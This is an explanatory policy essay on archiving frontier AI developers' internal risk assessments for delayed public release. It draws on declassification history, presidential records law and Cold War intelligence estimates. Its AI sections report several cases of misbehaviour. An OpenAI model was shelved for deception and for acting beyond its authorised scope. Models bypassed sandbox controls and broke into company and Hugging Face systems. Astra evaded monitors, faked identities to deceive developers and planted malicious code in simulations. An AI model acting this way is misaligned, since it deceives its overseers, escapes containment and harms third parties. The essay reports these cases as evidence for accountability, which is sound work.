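# Archiving the internal risk assessments of frontier AI developers for later release

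## What frontier AI developers write down and what the public sees

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Before it releases a model, its staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do. They also write risk assessments, which are judgements of what harm the model could do, how likely it is and what would prevent it. Managers then make a deployment decision, choosing whether to release, restrict, delay or shelve the model. With most major releases the company publishes a system card, which is a summary of its tests and the risks it found. The rest of the paperwork stays inside the company, which may lawfully delete much of it. Governments have a similar problem with military and diplomatic files, which many of them keep secret for a period and then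 open.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report from earlier that day that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model was due in October, in ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, until researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, provided the details. According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), the model showed what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception and went beyond its task without checking back. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting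 the actions it had taken.

So the public learned the direction of two results but not their size. The next day Jackson (2026) described the same two failings in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, a commentary in the AI newsletter Transformer, without giving a score, a pass mark or a number of trials. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell how badly the model failed. OpenAI said it "didn't quite meet the bar", which sounds like a near miss, but also described "high levels of deception", which sounds worse. Outsiders also can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September, would have passed the same bar.

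### The records behind one release

GPT-6 Astra reached release, so its path shows what a developer writes at each step. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI set out its three current review stages: research, use by employees, and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI was still tightening these rules while Astra was under review, so the stages match Astra's path only approximately.

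A review of this kind can leave seven kinds of record.

| Record | What it holds | What a later reader can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | The tests that staff chose, and the result that would count as a failure | Whether anyone moved the bar after seeing the results |
| Raw transcripts | Everything the model received and produced in each test | Whether the graders judged the behaviour correctly |
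| Scores | The graded results, for each version of the model | Whether the published figures are a fair selection |
| Risk assessment | The written judgement of harm, likelihood and safeguards | Whether the judgement follows from the scores |
| Dissenting comments | Objections from staff or advisers | What the decision-makers knew when they decided |
| Decision memo | The decision, the reasons and the names | Who answers for it |
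| System card | The public summary | What the company told everyone else |

The first public sign of Astra's risk assessment came on 7 August, in the Axios article *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI told the news site that it had run internal evaluations and could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. In cybersecurity, it roughly means that a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The framework's 2025 version requires safeguards against such a model during development, whatever the plans for release. Weeks before any customer saw Astra, the internal test result led OpenAI to expand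 its testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* of preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. On 3 September it released the model and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra did meet it. The published judgement moved from "cannot rule out" to "may meet" to "meets" in under four weeks. Successive drafts of the risk assessment, with the scores attached, would show which test changed the judgement, and probably other influences too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists outside research, market analyses, expert advice and experience with earlier models, as well as evaluations, among the sources of its assessments.

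One of Astra's alignment tests (which measure how well a model keeps to what its developers and users intend) is the clearest example of a score published without its transcripts. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Readers would need the transcripts to check whether a given flag was deserved or whether the graders missed a bad action. There is an ordinary reason to withhold them, since tasks from OpenAI's own engineers presumably contain its code, but that reason may be much weaker in ten years.

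Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards after the tests. The company's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. If leadership ever rejected a recommendation, any written record of the reasons on each side would be the most valuable part of the file.

The last record is the system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more than 70 pages long and includes findings unflattering to the company. It reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that the model could sometimes evade internal monitors under adversarial testing. The public learned much less about GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so shelving a model removes the usual occasion for one.

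### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is the middle stage, in which a company's own staff use a model for real work, outside the isolated environment where researchers train and test it. At OpenAI, a model at this stage can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. OpenAI treats the move as a large change in risk because isolation no longer provides most of the protection. The company relies more on the model's alignment, on classifiers that block dangerous requests, and on monitors that cover everything the model produces.

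Those monitors produce evidence that no test suite can. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model the company had trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole task histories, and then restored limited access. Anyone judging how far to trust pre-deployment tests needs cases like this one, with the earlier test results alongside the later failures. OpenAI also reviews the alerts from internal use before it releases a model, so these logs inform the release decision.

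Developers never release some of their models. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls that cut them off from the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI published an account on 26 August, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, wrote their own. A public account was hard to avoid because the incident affected another company, but OpenAI would have had much more discretion over disclosing a similar failure that affected only its own systems.

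System cards cover internal deployment only briefly. In the contents list of the GPT-6 Astra card, the chapter on it fits on page 7, while the chapters on monitorability take up nearly thirty pages. The simulation on internal Codex tasks has its own section elsewhere in the card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November for the models that followed, also has a chapter on internal deployment. It includes a change log, so even the public document has versions, and someone has to keep the old ones.

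### Making, keeping, showing and releasing

People arguing about transparency often treat four separate acts as one. A developer makes a record when someone writes down a judgement or saves a test's output, and keeps the record by not deleting it. It shows the record when it lets a regulator or an outside assessor read it in confidence, and releases it when it lets anyone read it.

Companies make quite different records. METR's 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists nine developers whose policies set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Two of the nine, xAI and Magic, relied heavily on benchmark scores to assess their models, and most of the others did not. A company that decides by benchmark might have little on file beyond the scores, and one that decides by discussion might have little at all unless someone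 took minutes. OpenAI recently argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it confirmed the shelving, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). It described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration for now.

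Internal records are worth keeping even after a company publishes its own account of events. On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's account, as reported by 日本時事新聞, monitors noticed within 15 minutes, a person began a review three minutes later, and the work stopped after two and a half hours. Those figures are based on logs, and if the logs are lost, nobody can check the published timeline. Some new AI laws require developers to keep certain documents for a set period, but that duty doesn't give the public a right to read them.

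Developers increasingly give outside groups access to their internal work. In November 2026 OpenAI began the program described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols provide for a secure on-site environment, a way to settle disputes, and "publication and responsible disclosure periods". In computer security, responsible disclosure usually means that whoever finds a flaw tells the company first and the public later, after the company has had time to fix it.

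Developers still mostly decide what to release. According to EconoTimes, any OpenAI employee can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. When the group decides against disclosure, its reasons are also worth archiving.

### Accountability and study

People want these records for two purposes. One is to hold somebody responsible, which requires names, dates, dissenting comments and the decision memo, released soon enough for the people concerned to answer for what they did. The other is to find out how good the judgements were. For that, researchers need records of many decisions, including routine ones and ones that turned out well, with test plans, scores and transcripts in a form that allows comparison. They need names much less, and they can wait longer for the records.

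When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, according to Jackson, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In these simulations, it created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The two findings do not strictly conflict, because the tests differed and the model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the behaviour concerning because the model also attacked targets it had described as real.

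Someone seeking accountability would ask whether OpenAI's staff had seen signs of this before 3 September, and who decided that the signs were tolerable. A researcher would ask how often a finding of "better aligned" survives the first month of outside testing. The researcher could not answer that from one model. A collection of system cards would not be enough either, because almost all of them cover models that passed. The sample should also include models that were refused release, though these are harder to score. Nobody will see what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done in public use, so a later researcher could at best examine its test results, or test the model again if OpenAI has kept it.

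The purposes can also conflict. Staff who expect a memo to be used against them may leave out their doubts, which would give later researchers a less candid record.

### The question and the main positions

Should frontier AI developers have to keep complete records of their risk decisions and release them to the public after a set time or event, on terms fixed in advance?

One option is to leave publication to the developers, roughly as happens now. They know which details would help an attacker, and they can publish quickly. The GPT-6 Astra card is evidence that a company will sometimes publish unwelcome results about its own product. But companies have no commercial reason to publicly document some models, especially those that are shelved or used only by staff. A developer also chooses which results go into the card, and readers cannot see what it left out.

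Jackson instead thinks governments should assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. He thinks OpenAI was probably right about GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have been the one to decide. His reasons are the money at stake, the likelihood that rivals will be less careful, and OpenAI's apparent weeks-long delay in telling officials that its agents had accessed Australian government medical data. Government assessment would give the records to someone with the power to act on them. It would not by itself make them public, since a regulator can keep its files closed for as long as a company can, and then the public could not examine the regulator's judgement either.

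Under delayed release, developers would have to record their risk assessments at the time but could publish them later, when many reasons for secrecy have faded. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card less than eleven weeks after it released GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, the commercial value of an old model's test results should fall quickly, while the results become more useful for judging the company's foresight as the consequences become known. Delayed release would do little for people harmed by a bad decision in the meantime, so prompt incident reports and outside review would still be necessary.

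Opponents argue that promising later release would damage the record or cause harm itself. A transcript in which a model gives real help with a biological weapon may be as dangerous in twenty years as it is now. Lawyers would object as well. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments, EconoTimes reported, and a company facing such a suit has a strong reason to want fewer frank documents. Opponents may still accept a closed archive, or one open only to vetted researchers. Much of the disagreement depends on a factual question, how much people hold back when they know that strangers will one day read what they wrote. Governments and central banks that publish their deliberations after a delay provide evidence on this.

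## How governments keep secret records and release them later

The United States government sets an end date for most of its secrets when it creates them. The rules are in Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information*, which President Obama issued in 2009. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and a later president can replace it without a vote in Congress. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the secrecy system, reported that the order was still in force in August 2026 in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

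### How an official classifies a document

In the United States, only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with written authority may classify new information. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security. Information is classified as Confidential if disclosure would cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The executive order on classification bans using it to hide lawbreaking or error, or to prevent embarrassment. The official marks the document with a name or identifier, a brief reason, and the date or event that will trigger declassification. If the official can't determine an earlier date, the document stays classified for ten years, or up to 25 if the material is sensitive enough.

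Most classified documents are classified because they quote or summarise material that was already classified. Anyone who writes such a document must carry over the original markings, and needs no special authority to do so. One over-cautious decision can therefore spread to many documents. In fiscal year 2014, officials made 46,800 original classification decisions and about 77.5 million derivative ones, which carry over existing markings, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2015).

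Agencies also write guides that tell staff what to classify and for how long. ISOO examined nine of them in fiscal year 2024 and found fault with eight, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader, and one did not properly specify when secrecy should end. The sample was small and covered only three agencies, but ISOO's director also wrote to the president of "longstanding systemic issues of overclassification" across the government.

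### Release at 25 years

A classified record loses its classification on 31 December of the year it turns 25, even if nobody has reviewed it. At least a year beforehand, an agency that wants to keep the information secret must describe it, explain why it still needs protection and propose a new date or event for its release.

The order allows exemptions on nine grounds. They cover intelligence sources and methods, information that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, codes, advanced weapons technology, war plans, foreign relations, the safety of the president and other protected people, current emergency plans and vulnerabilities, and anything that must stay closed under a statute or treaty. Several apply only if release would still cause harm. An old war plan, for example, is exempt only if it remains in effect or parts of it survive in an active plan.

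| Age of the record | What may stay secret | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 years | Anything that still meets the standard for classification | The official who classified it, or a successor |
| 25 to 50 years | Specific information under one of the nine grounds | The agency head, whom an appeals panel can overrule |
| 50 to 75 years | Human intelligence sources, key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, and other information in extraordinary cases | The agency head, whom the panel can overrule |
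| Over 75 years | Specific information that an agency head proposes | The panel, which must formally approve |

The order states that no information may remain classified indefinitely, though the last row of the table shows a narrow way to keep extending classification. ISOO (2026) published a comprehensive list of the exemptions the panel had approved on 3 August.

Many documents contain information from several agencies, and each agency has a right to review its own part. The National Declassification Center, which the 2009 order created, sends these documents to the agencies concerned. If an agency gives no final answer within a year, its information is automatically declassified.

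The 25-year rule covers only records that have permanent historical value. An agency can keep the rest secret until their scheduled destruction date. The National Archives says that it keeps only 1 to 3 per cent of federal records permanently, so most are eventually destroyed.

President Clinton introduced automatic declassification at 25 years in a 1995 order, but the White House postponed its start several times, finally to the end of 2006. Agencies still had a reason to pay people to review their records, because unread pages would eventually be declassified without review. They reviewed 1.4 billion pages from October 1995 onwards, according to ISOO's *2005 Declassification Report* (2005). In fiscal year 2014, they reviewed 64.6 million pages outside the separate system for public requests and declassified only 27.8 million, or 43 per cent.

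### Nuclear weapons data

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, makes information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it. The law calls this information Restricted Data. The 25-year date does not apply to it because that date was set by executive order, which cannot override a statute. The information stays secret until the Department of Energy finds that publishing it would pose no undue risk.

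Nuclear weapon designs stay sensitive because the physics does not go out of date. A design from the 1950s would still help a country trying to build its first bomb, whereas a diplomatic cable from the same decade would probably not embarrass anyone alive today.

This exception has slowed the release of other records. After finding that agencies had released some nuclear data when they opened old files, Congress in 1998 required a page-by-page check of historical records unless they were highly unlikely to contain such data. Reviewers therefore have to read many pages that have nothing to do with weapons.

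### Requests and appeals

Members of the public can also ask an agency to review a particular document before its declassification date, if they describe it well enough for staff to find it. The order excludes documents that are the subject of a pending lawsuit, certain intelligence files and the papers of the sitting president. In fiscal year 2014, agencies reviewed 597,498 pages on request. They released 62 per cent in full and 32 per cent in part, and kept 6 per cent secret. These figures suggest that agencies often find little reason for secrecy when they have to review a document, but they do not show how much of all classified material needs protection, because requesters choose what to ask for.

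If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members come from the departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House. The CIA also takes part in cases about its own information. The panel publishes its rulings. They bind the whole government, and only the president can reverse them.

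According to ISOO's annual tallies, the panel has released at least some material that an agency wanted to withhold in well over half of the documents it has decided. That rate is high for documents that agencies had already reviewed and refused to release, but the people who appeal are not typical requesters. LLRX's *Unlocking History*, a study of the process, found that a small group of researchers files most of the appeals, and they presumably know which refusals are weak.

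The panel's power has varied with the president. In 2003 President George W. Bush gave the intelligence agencies a veto over its rulings. Obama's order removed the veto, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted at the time. The panel is independent only of the agency whose decision it reviews. In its August notice on appeal procedures, ISOO (2026) described the panel as a presidential body that supports the president's authority over national security.

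The panel's main weakness is delay. In August 2026 more than 1,200 appeals were waiting, over half of them because an agency had missed its deadline for a first response or a final decision. In those cases the panel often had no agency decision to review. LLRX found that most cases take many years and that requesters have little idea when their turn will come, because the panel does not take appeals in order of arrival. Under ISOO's new procedures, the panel will look for rulings that can settle several appeals at once and vote on whether to send undecided cases back to the agencies. Staff will track the returned cases, but those requesters will again be waiting for the agency that missed the deadline.

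### The missing coup

The State Department has published its official collection of diplomatic documents, *Foreign Relations of the United States*, since 1861. The volume on Iran from 1951 to 1954, issued in 1989, left out the CIA's part in the August 1953 coup, in which the agency and British intelligence helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. The omission was obvious to specialists because Kermit Roosevelt, the CIA officer who ran the operation, had published a memoir about it ten years earlier. Warren Cohen, the historian who chaired the series' advisory committee, resigned in protest in 1990.

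Congress responded in October 1991 with Public Law 102-138. The law requires the series to be a thorough, accurate and reliable record, and to be published within 30 years of the events. It forbids editors from omitting anything to hide a defect of policy. Other agencies must give the State Department's historians access to their files and finish declassification reviews within 120 days. The law also gave the advisory committee, most of whose members are outside scholars, a formal role in checking the work.

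The corrected volume came out in June 2017, almost 64 years after the coup. It was delayed partly because officials feared it would disturb nuclear negotiations with Iran.

In May 1997 the CIA told the *New York Times* that decades earlier it had destroyed or lost almost all its files on the coup. Two of its directors, Robert Gates in 1992 and James Woolsey in 1993, had publicly promised to release those files. For some thirty years, historians had pressed for a release date for records that mostly no longer existed. The destruction stayed secret because the files themselves were secret. A public list of the agency's files, even without their contents, would have exposed the loss much sooner.

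The State Department still misses the 1991 deadline. In 2025 it released its first volume on the foreign policy of President George H. W. Bush, two years after the legal deadline for even the last events of his presidency, which ended in January 1993. The department's *Report to Congress on FRUS for 2025* identifies slow declassification reviews by other agencies as the largest obstacle. Those agencies face no automatic consequence for being late, unlike an agency that ignores a referral under the 25-year rule.

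### From 50 years to 20 in Britain

Britain has twice shortened the time it keeps government records closed. The Public Records Act of 1958 opened most of them after 50 years, and an amendment in 1967 cut the period to 30. In 2009 a review chaired by Paul Dacre recommended 15 years, but Parliament settled on 20 in the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. To make the change manageable, departments began a ten-year transition in 2013, transferring two years' worth of records each year.

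With the shorter period, many of the people involved are still working when the papers open, and a minister who took a decision at 45 will probably still be alive to explain it. Under the 50-year rule, release mostly served historians. Since 2005, a freedom of information law has also let people request newer papers, so the fixed date now matters mainly for records that nobody has requested.

British departments can still keep sensitive records for longer with a minister's approval, after an advisory council has considered the case. This process and the shorter closure periods have no effect on records that a department fails to declare. In 2011, during a lawsuit by Kenyans whom the colonial government had detained in the 1950s, the Foreign Office acknowledged that it was holding about 8,800 undeclared files from 37 former colonies. Historians had not known of the collection. Officials had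 also destroyed many colonial files before the colonies became independent.

### More records than people can read

Both countries designed their rules for paper. In 2009 the US National Archives had a backlog of more than 400 million pages, and Obama gave officials until the end of 2013 to deal with it. Electronic records are growing much faster. In 2012 the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president, reported that one intelligence agency was producing about a petabyte of classified data every 18 months. The board estimated that two million employees would need a year to review that amount by hand.

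The 2009 order lets an agency delay automatic release by up to five years if the storage medium makes review harder or more expensive. The delay does little when there are more records than staff could ever read. Agencies could release those records unread and accept that some will expose a source, keep them all closed, or use software to do most of the sorting. AI-assisted declassification was one of the main subjects of the Public Interest Declassification Board's *2025 Annual Report*. ISOO reported in 2025 that much government information was still on paper, so progress also depends on digitizing records.

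Review backlogs keep records secret longer than intended. A document that no longer meets the standard for classification may stay closed for years because nobody has had time to look at it. The public cannot tell such a document from one that is still dangerous to release.

### The fight over presidential records

The president's papers come under a separate law, which is now in dispute. Until the 1970s, presidents took their papers home as private property. After Richard Nixon resigned in 1974, he reached an agreement that would have let him take more than 40 million pages and his Oval Office tapes to California, and would have allowed the tapes to be destroyed eventually. Congress passed a law to block the agreement, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1977. In 1978, Congress passed the Presidential Records Act, which made the records of later presidents public property.

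According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026), the Presidential Records Act requires presidents to document their decisions and preserve the records. The National Archives takes custody when a president leaves office. Public access can begin five years later, and a president can restrict certain categories for up to 12 years. Nixon owned his papers when Congress took them, so in 2000 the government agreed to pay his estate $18 million. That precedent matters for AI companies because they own their files.

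On 1 April 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal advice the executive branch by custom treats as binding, declared the Presidential Records Act invalid (*Constitutionality of the Presidential Records Act*, 2026). It argued that Congress has no power to preserve presidential records merely for posterity, or to regulate an office that the Constitution created. In its view, Congress could no more take a president's papers than those of a Supreme Court justice.

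The next day the White House Counsel's Office made preservation voluntary and told staff not to keep text messages except in narrow circumstances, according to the American Historical Association (2026), one of the groups that sued.

The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the opinion did not address Congress's constitutional power to make rules for property that belongs to the United States, a power that may be the strongest basis for the act. The opinion treats the act largely as a means for Congress to obtain presidential papers, but only one provision gives congressional committees access. If a court struck down one part, the whole act would not necessarily fall, because Congress wrote into it that the rest should survive.

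On 20 May Judge John Bates found the act "likely constitutional" and ordered most White House staff to keep preserving records while the case continues. The order does not cover President Trump or Vice President Vance, according to CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law*. Bates also suggested that the lack of another scandal on the scale of Watergate was a sign that the act works. That is weak evidence, because much else changed after Nixon and a scandal could have stayed hidden.

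The government appealed, telling the court that keeping all these records is a burden and could discourage advisers from speaking honestly to the president, according to NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). The historians replied that in almost 50 years the administration could not point to one case of the act stopping a president from doing the job. Neither argument settles whether advisers have become more guarded, because there is no record of the memos they chose not to write. Michael Edney, a lawyer who worked in George W. Bush's White House, thought Congress could probably pass a careful preservation law but saw constitutional problems in the act's provisions on congressional access and presumed public release.

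Three appeals judges heard the case on 16 October 2026. They pressed the government's lawyer hard to name a limit on a president's authority over work documents, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. They had not ruled by late October, and the losing side could appeal to the Supreme Court.

Preserved papers are also useful long before the public sees them. John Bellinger, a legal adviser on Bush's National Security Council, told NPR that he and his colleagues sometimes requested President Clinton's papers to find out what Clinton and foreign leaders had said to each other. Often no other record of those conversations existed.

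### What made release happen

A default release date works when the agency that wants secrecy has to act to keep it. Under the same executive order, an agency loses its claim to secrecy if it ignores a referral from the National Declassification Center for a year, but it can keep a document closed by ignoring a request from a member of the public, which then joins the appeals queue.

Secret records also needed a reviewer from outside the agencies, which had refused to release the documents that the appeals panel later opened. In 1990 Warren Cohen had no power over the Iran volume and could only resign, but the 1991 law gave his successors a formal role in the process. The panel's backlog of 1,200 cases shows that a reviewer also needs enough staff and a deadline. An archive of AI companies' risk assessments would need its own default release date and outside reviewer, and it would have to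 decide which material, like nuclear weapons data, should never open automatically.

The legal duty to preserve records matters most, because the other failures can be corrected later. The State Department added the CIA's role in the coup to its history 28 years after leaving it out, but it could use only the documents that had survived.

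## US estimates of Soviet forces and what historians learned from them

The CIA kept its forecasts of Soviet military power, unlike its files on the 1953 coup in Iran. A few weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved, it promised to open them. Historians can now compare these secret forecasts with what the Soviet Union actually did. Like an AI developer's risk assessment, each forecast was an expert judgement about a danger nobody could see clearly, and expensive decisions depended on it.

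### How the agencies wrote an estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is an assessment, usually a forecast, that the US intelligence agencies produce together for the president and senior officials. "Estimate" meant that the contents were partly speculative, and "national" meant that every agency had agreed or had a chance to record its disagreement. The CIA's *Intentions and Capabilities* (1996), a collection by its historian Donald Steury, explains the process. From 1950 to 1973, a small Board of National Estimates, many of whose members were academics, drafted the estimates from material the agencies supplied. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, led the board for most of that time.

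Agency representatives then argued over the wording in a series of meetings. If an agency still objected, its chief could state his own view in a footnote. The main text followed the judgement of the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and was legally responsible for every estimate. The representatives informally settled most minor disagreements and a surprising number of major ones, so the footnotes record only the disputes they could not settle.

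In February 1992, three years before the 25-year rule existed, CIA director Robert Gates promised to review all estimates on the Soviet Union that were at least ten years old. By 1993 the CIA had released several hundred, mostly on subjects other than long-range nuclear forces. In November 1994 it declassified 80 on those forces, with some passages removed. Steury's collection contains 41 documents from 1950 to 1983. He printed only extracts from the longer ones, but the CIA sent the full declassified versions to the National Archives, so readers can check what he left out.

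The analysts wrote these estimates for a small group of officials and had little reason to expect outside readers. Their frankness is therefore weak evidence of how people write when they know the release date in advance.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December US intelligence agencies forecast up to 500 deployed Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. The expected Soviet lead became known as the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The Soviets had four deployed ICBMs in 1961, according to *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history by the former CIA analyst Garthoff.

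| Date of estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBM strength | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963, depending on the agency | 105 to 120 in October 1963 |
| September 1961 | 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963 | 105 to 120 in October 1963 |
| October 1963 | 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1969 | 1,450 in 1971 |

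The figures for October 1963 are themselves an American estimate, but by then the agencies had satellite photographs of the launch sites.

The released texts show how analysts produced such large numbers from so little evidence. For the February 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which the U.S. State Department has since published, they calculated that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers to cripple American bomber bases. They saw no sign of the crash programme this would take, so they settled on a smaller force that seemed to suit Soviet aims. In the August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, also published by the department, they conceded that they had no direct evidence of the production rate. They could not identify any troop training for the missiles, or any operational launch site apart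 from the test range. They described three possible Soviet programmes, and each agency chose the one it found most likely.

The Air Force chose the largest programme, with 700 launchers by mid-1963, and the Army and Navy chose the smallest, with 200. In a footnote, the Army's intelligence chief argued that much of the evidence pointed to a small force, and that his colleagues were overestimating because they had dismissed this evidence as insufficient. He was right about the direction of the error. The agencies had also disagreed about a long pause in Soviet missile tests in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, Army and Navy thought the Soviets had technical problems, while the Air Force thought they had finished testing and were already deploying the missile. Without the footnotes and the record of which agency chose which programme, historians would know only that the agencies as a group had been wrong.

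The Air Force flew America's bombers and operated its ICBMs, so a large Soviet force helped its case for funding. That interest doesn't explain the whole error. State Department intelligence didn't buy missiles, and its estimate was nearly as high. Even the Army and Navy had forecast about 140 missiles for mid-1961, 35 times the actual number. Garthoff blames a lack of information and a habit of assuming the worst because it seemed prudent.

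Satellite photographs led the agencies to cut their estimate of current strength in September 1961. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the U.S. State Department has also published, gave a range of 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented again and put the figure for mid-1961 at about 50.

After this correction, the agencies began to underestimate Soviet forces. Their October 1963 forecast for 1969, in the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), was far too low. Anyone who read only the estimates from 1957 to 1961 would conclude that American intelligence always exaggerated the Soviet threat. Historians needed the whole series, including years that caused no public argument, to see that the error changed direction.

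### Missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began shipping large quantities of weapons to Cuba. On 19 September the agencies issued a special estimate, *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), whose conclusions the CIA published thirty years later. The agencies judged that the main purpose of the buildup was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They wrote that nuclear missiles in Cuba would bring the Soviets "considerable military advantage" but would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date", and they thought a submarine base was more likely. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

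Kent (1964) defended the estimate two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, an article in the CIA's classified journal. He argued first that his analysts had not ignored any warnings. The CIA had collected more than a thousand reports from observers in Cuba over six months, and its inspector general later found eight that might have referred to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of those should have made an analyst stop and think, but none had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved the observers wrong.

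Without direct evidence, the analysts reasoned from past behaviour. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and Kent's team assumed those leaders knew how angry Americans were about Castro, so putting missiles in Cuba looked like a reckless gamble. Kent defended his decision not to present the worst case by arguing that officials who hear constant warnings stop listening, or become frightened and choose a bad policy. He thought no method could reliably predict when a foreign leader would make a terrible mistake. He added that his analysts had been right about how the United States would react, since the Soviets had to back down.

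Michael Douglas Smith's *The Perils of Analysis* (2007), in the same journal, found the weak step in this argument. The estimate assumed that Moscow understood the American mood, but nobody had tested that assumption and the estimate did not state it openly. If it had, a reader could have challenged the assumption, or the United States could have told the Soviets plainly how it felt. Khrushchev expected that the Americans would not dare to attack once the missiles were ready to fire, a plan the analysts apparently never considered.

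Kent's claim that the error was unavoidable is also hard to accept because John McCone, the CIA's director, avoided it. He told a National Security Council group on 10 August that he expected the Soviets to install missiles. *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, sent the day before the estimate was approved, shows he knew that the draft discussed the possibility in detail. His view is missing from the published conclusions, although the estimate was legally his. Agency chiefs could use footnotes to disagree with the director, but the director had no obvious way to disagree with his own estimate. A historian with only the final text would not know that the head of the CIA thought it was wrong.

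People who had read the estimate later disagreed about its wording. Kent recalled the phrase "highly unlikely". Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, wrote that the agencies had ruled out a missile base "without reservation". Abbot Smith, one of Kent's colleagues, insisted that the authors had never even called the missiles improbable. The published conclusions contain a clear argument against missiles but no explicit probability. Because the CIA kept and released the text, readers can check these recollections.

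### Team B

By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who reviewed intelligence for the White House, believed that the estimates understated Soviet progress. The board had some reason to think so, since the forecasts of the 1960s had been too low. It proposed that outside experts analyse the same secret data as the agencies and compete with them. William Colby, then director of the CIA, put the board off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

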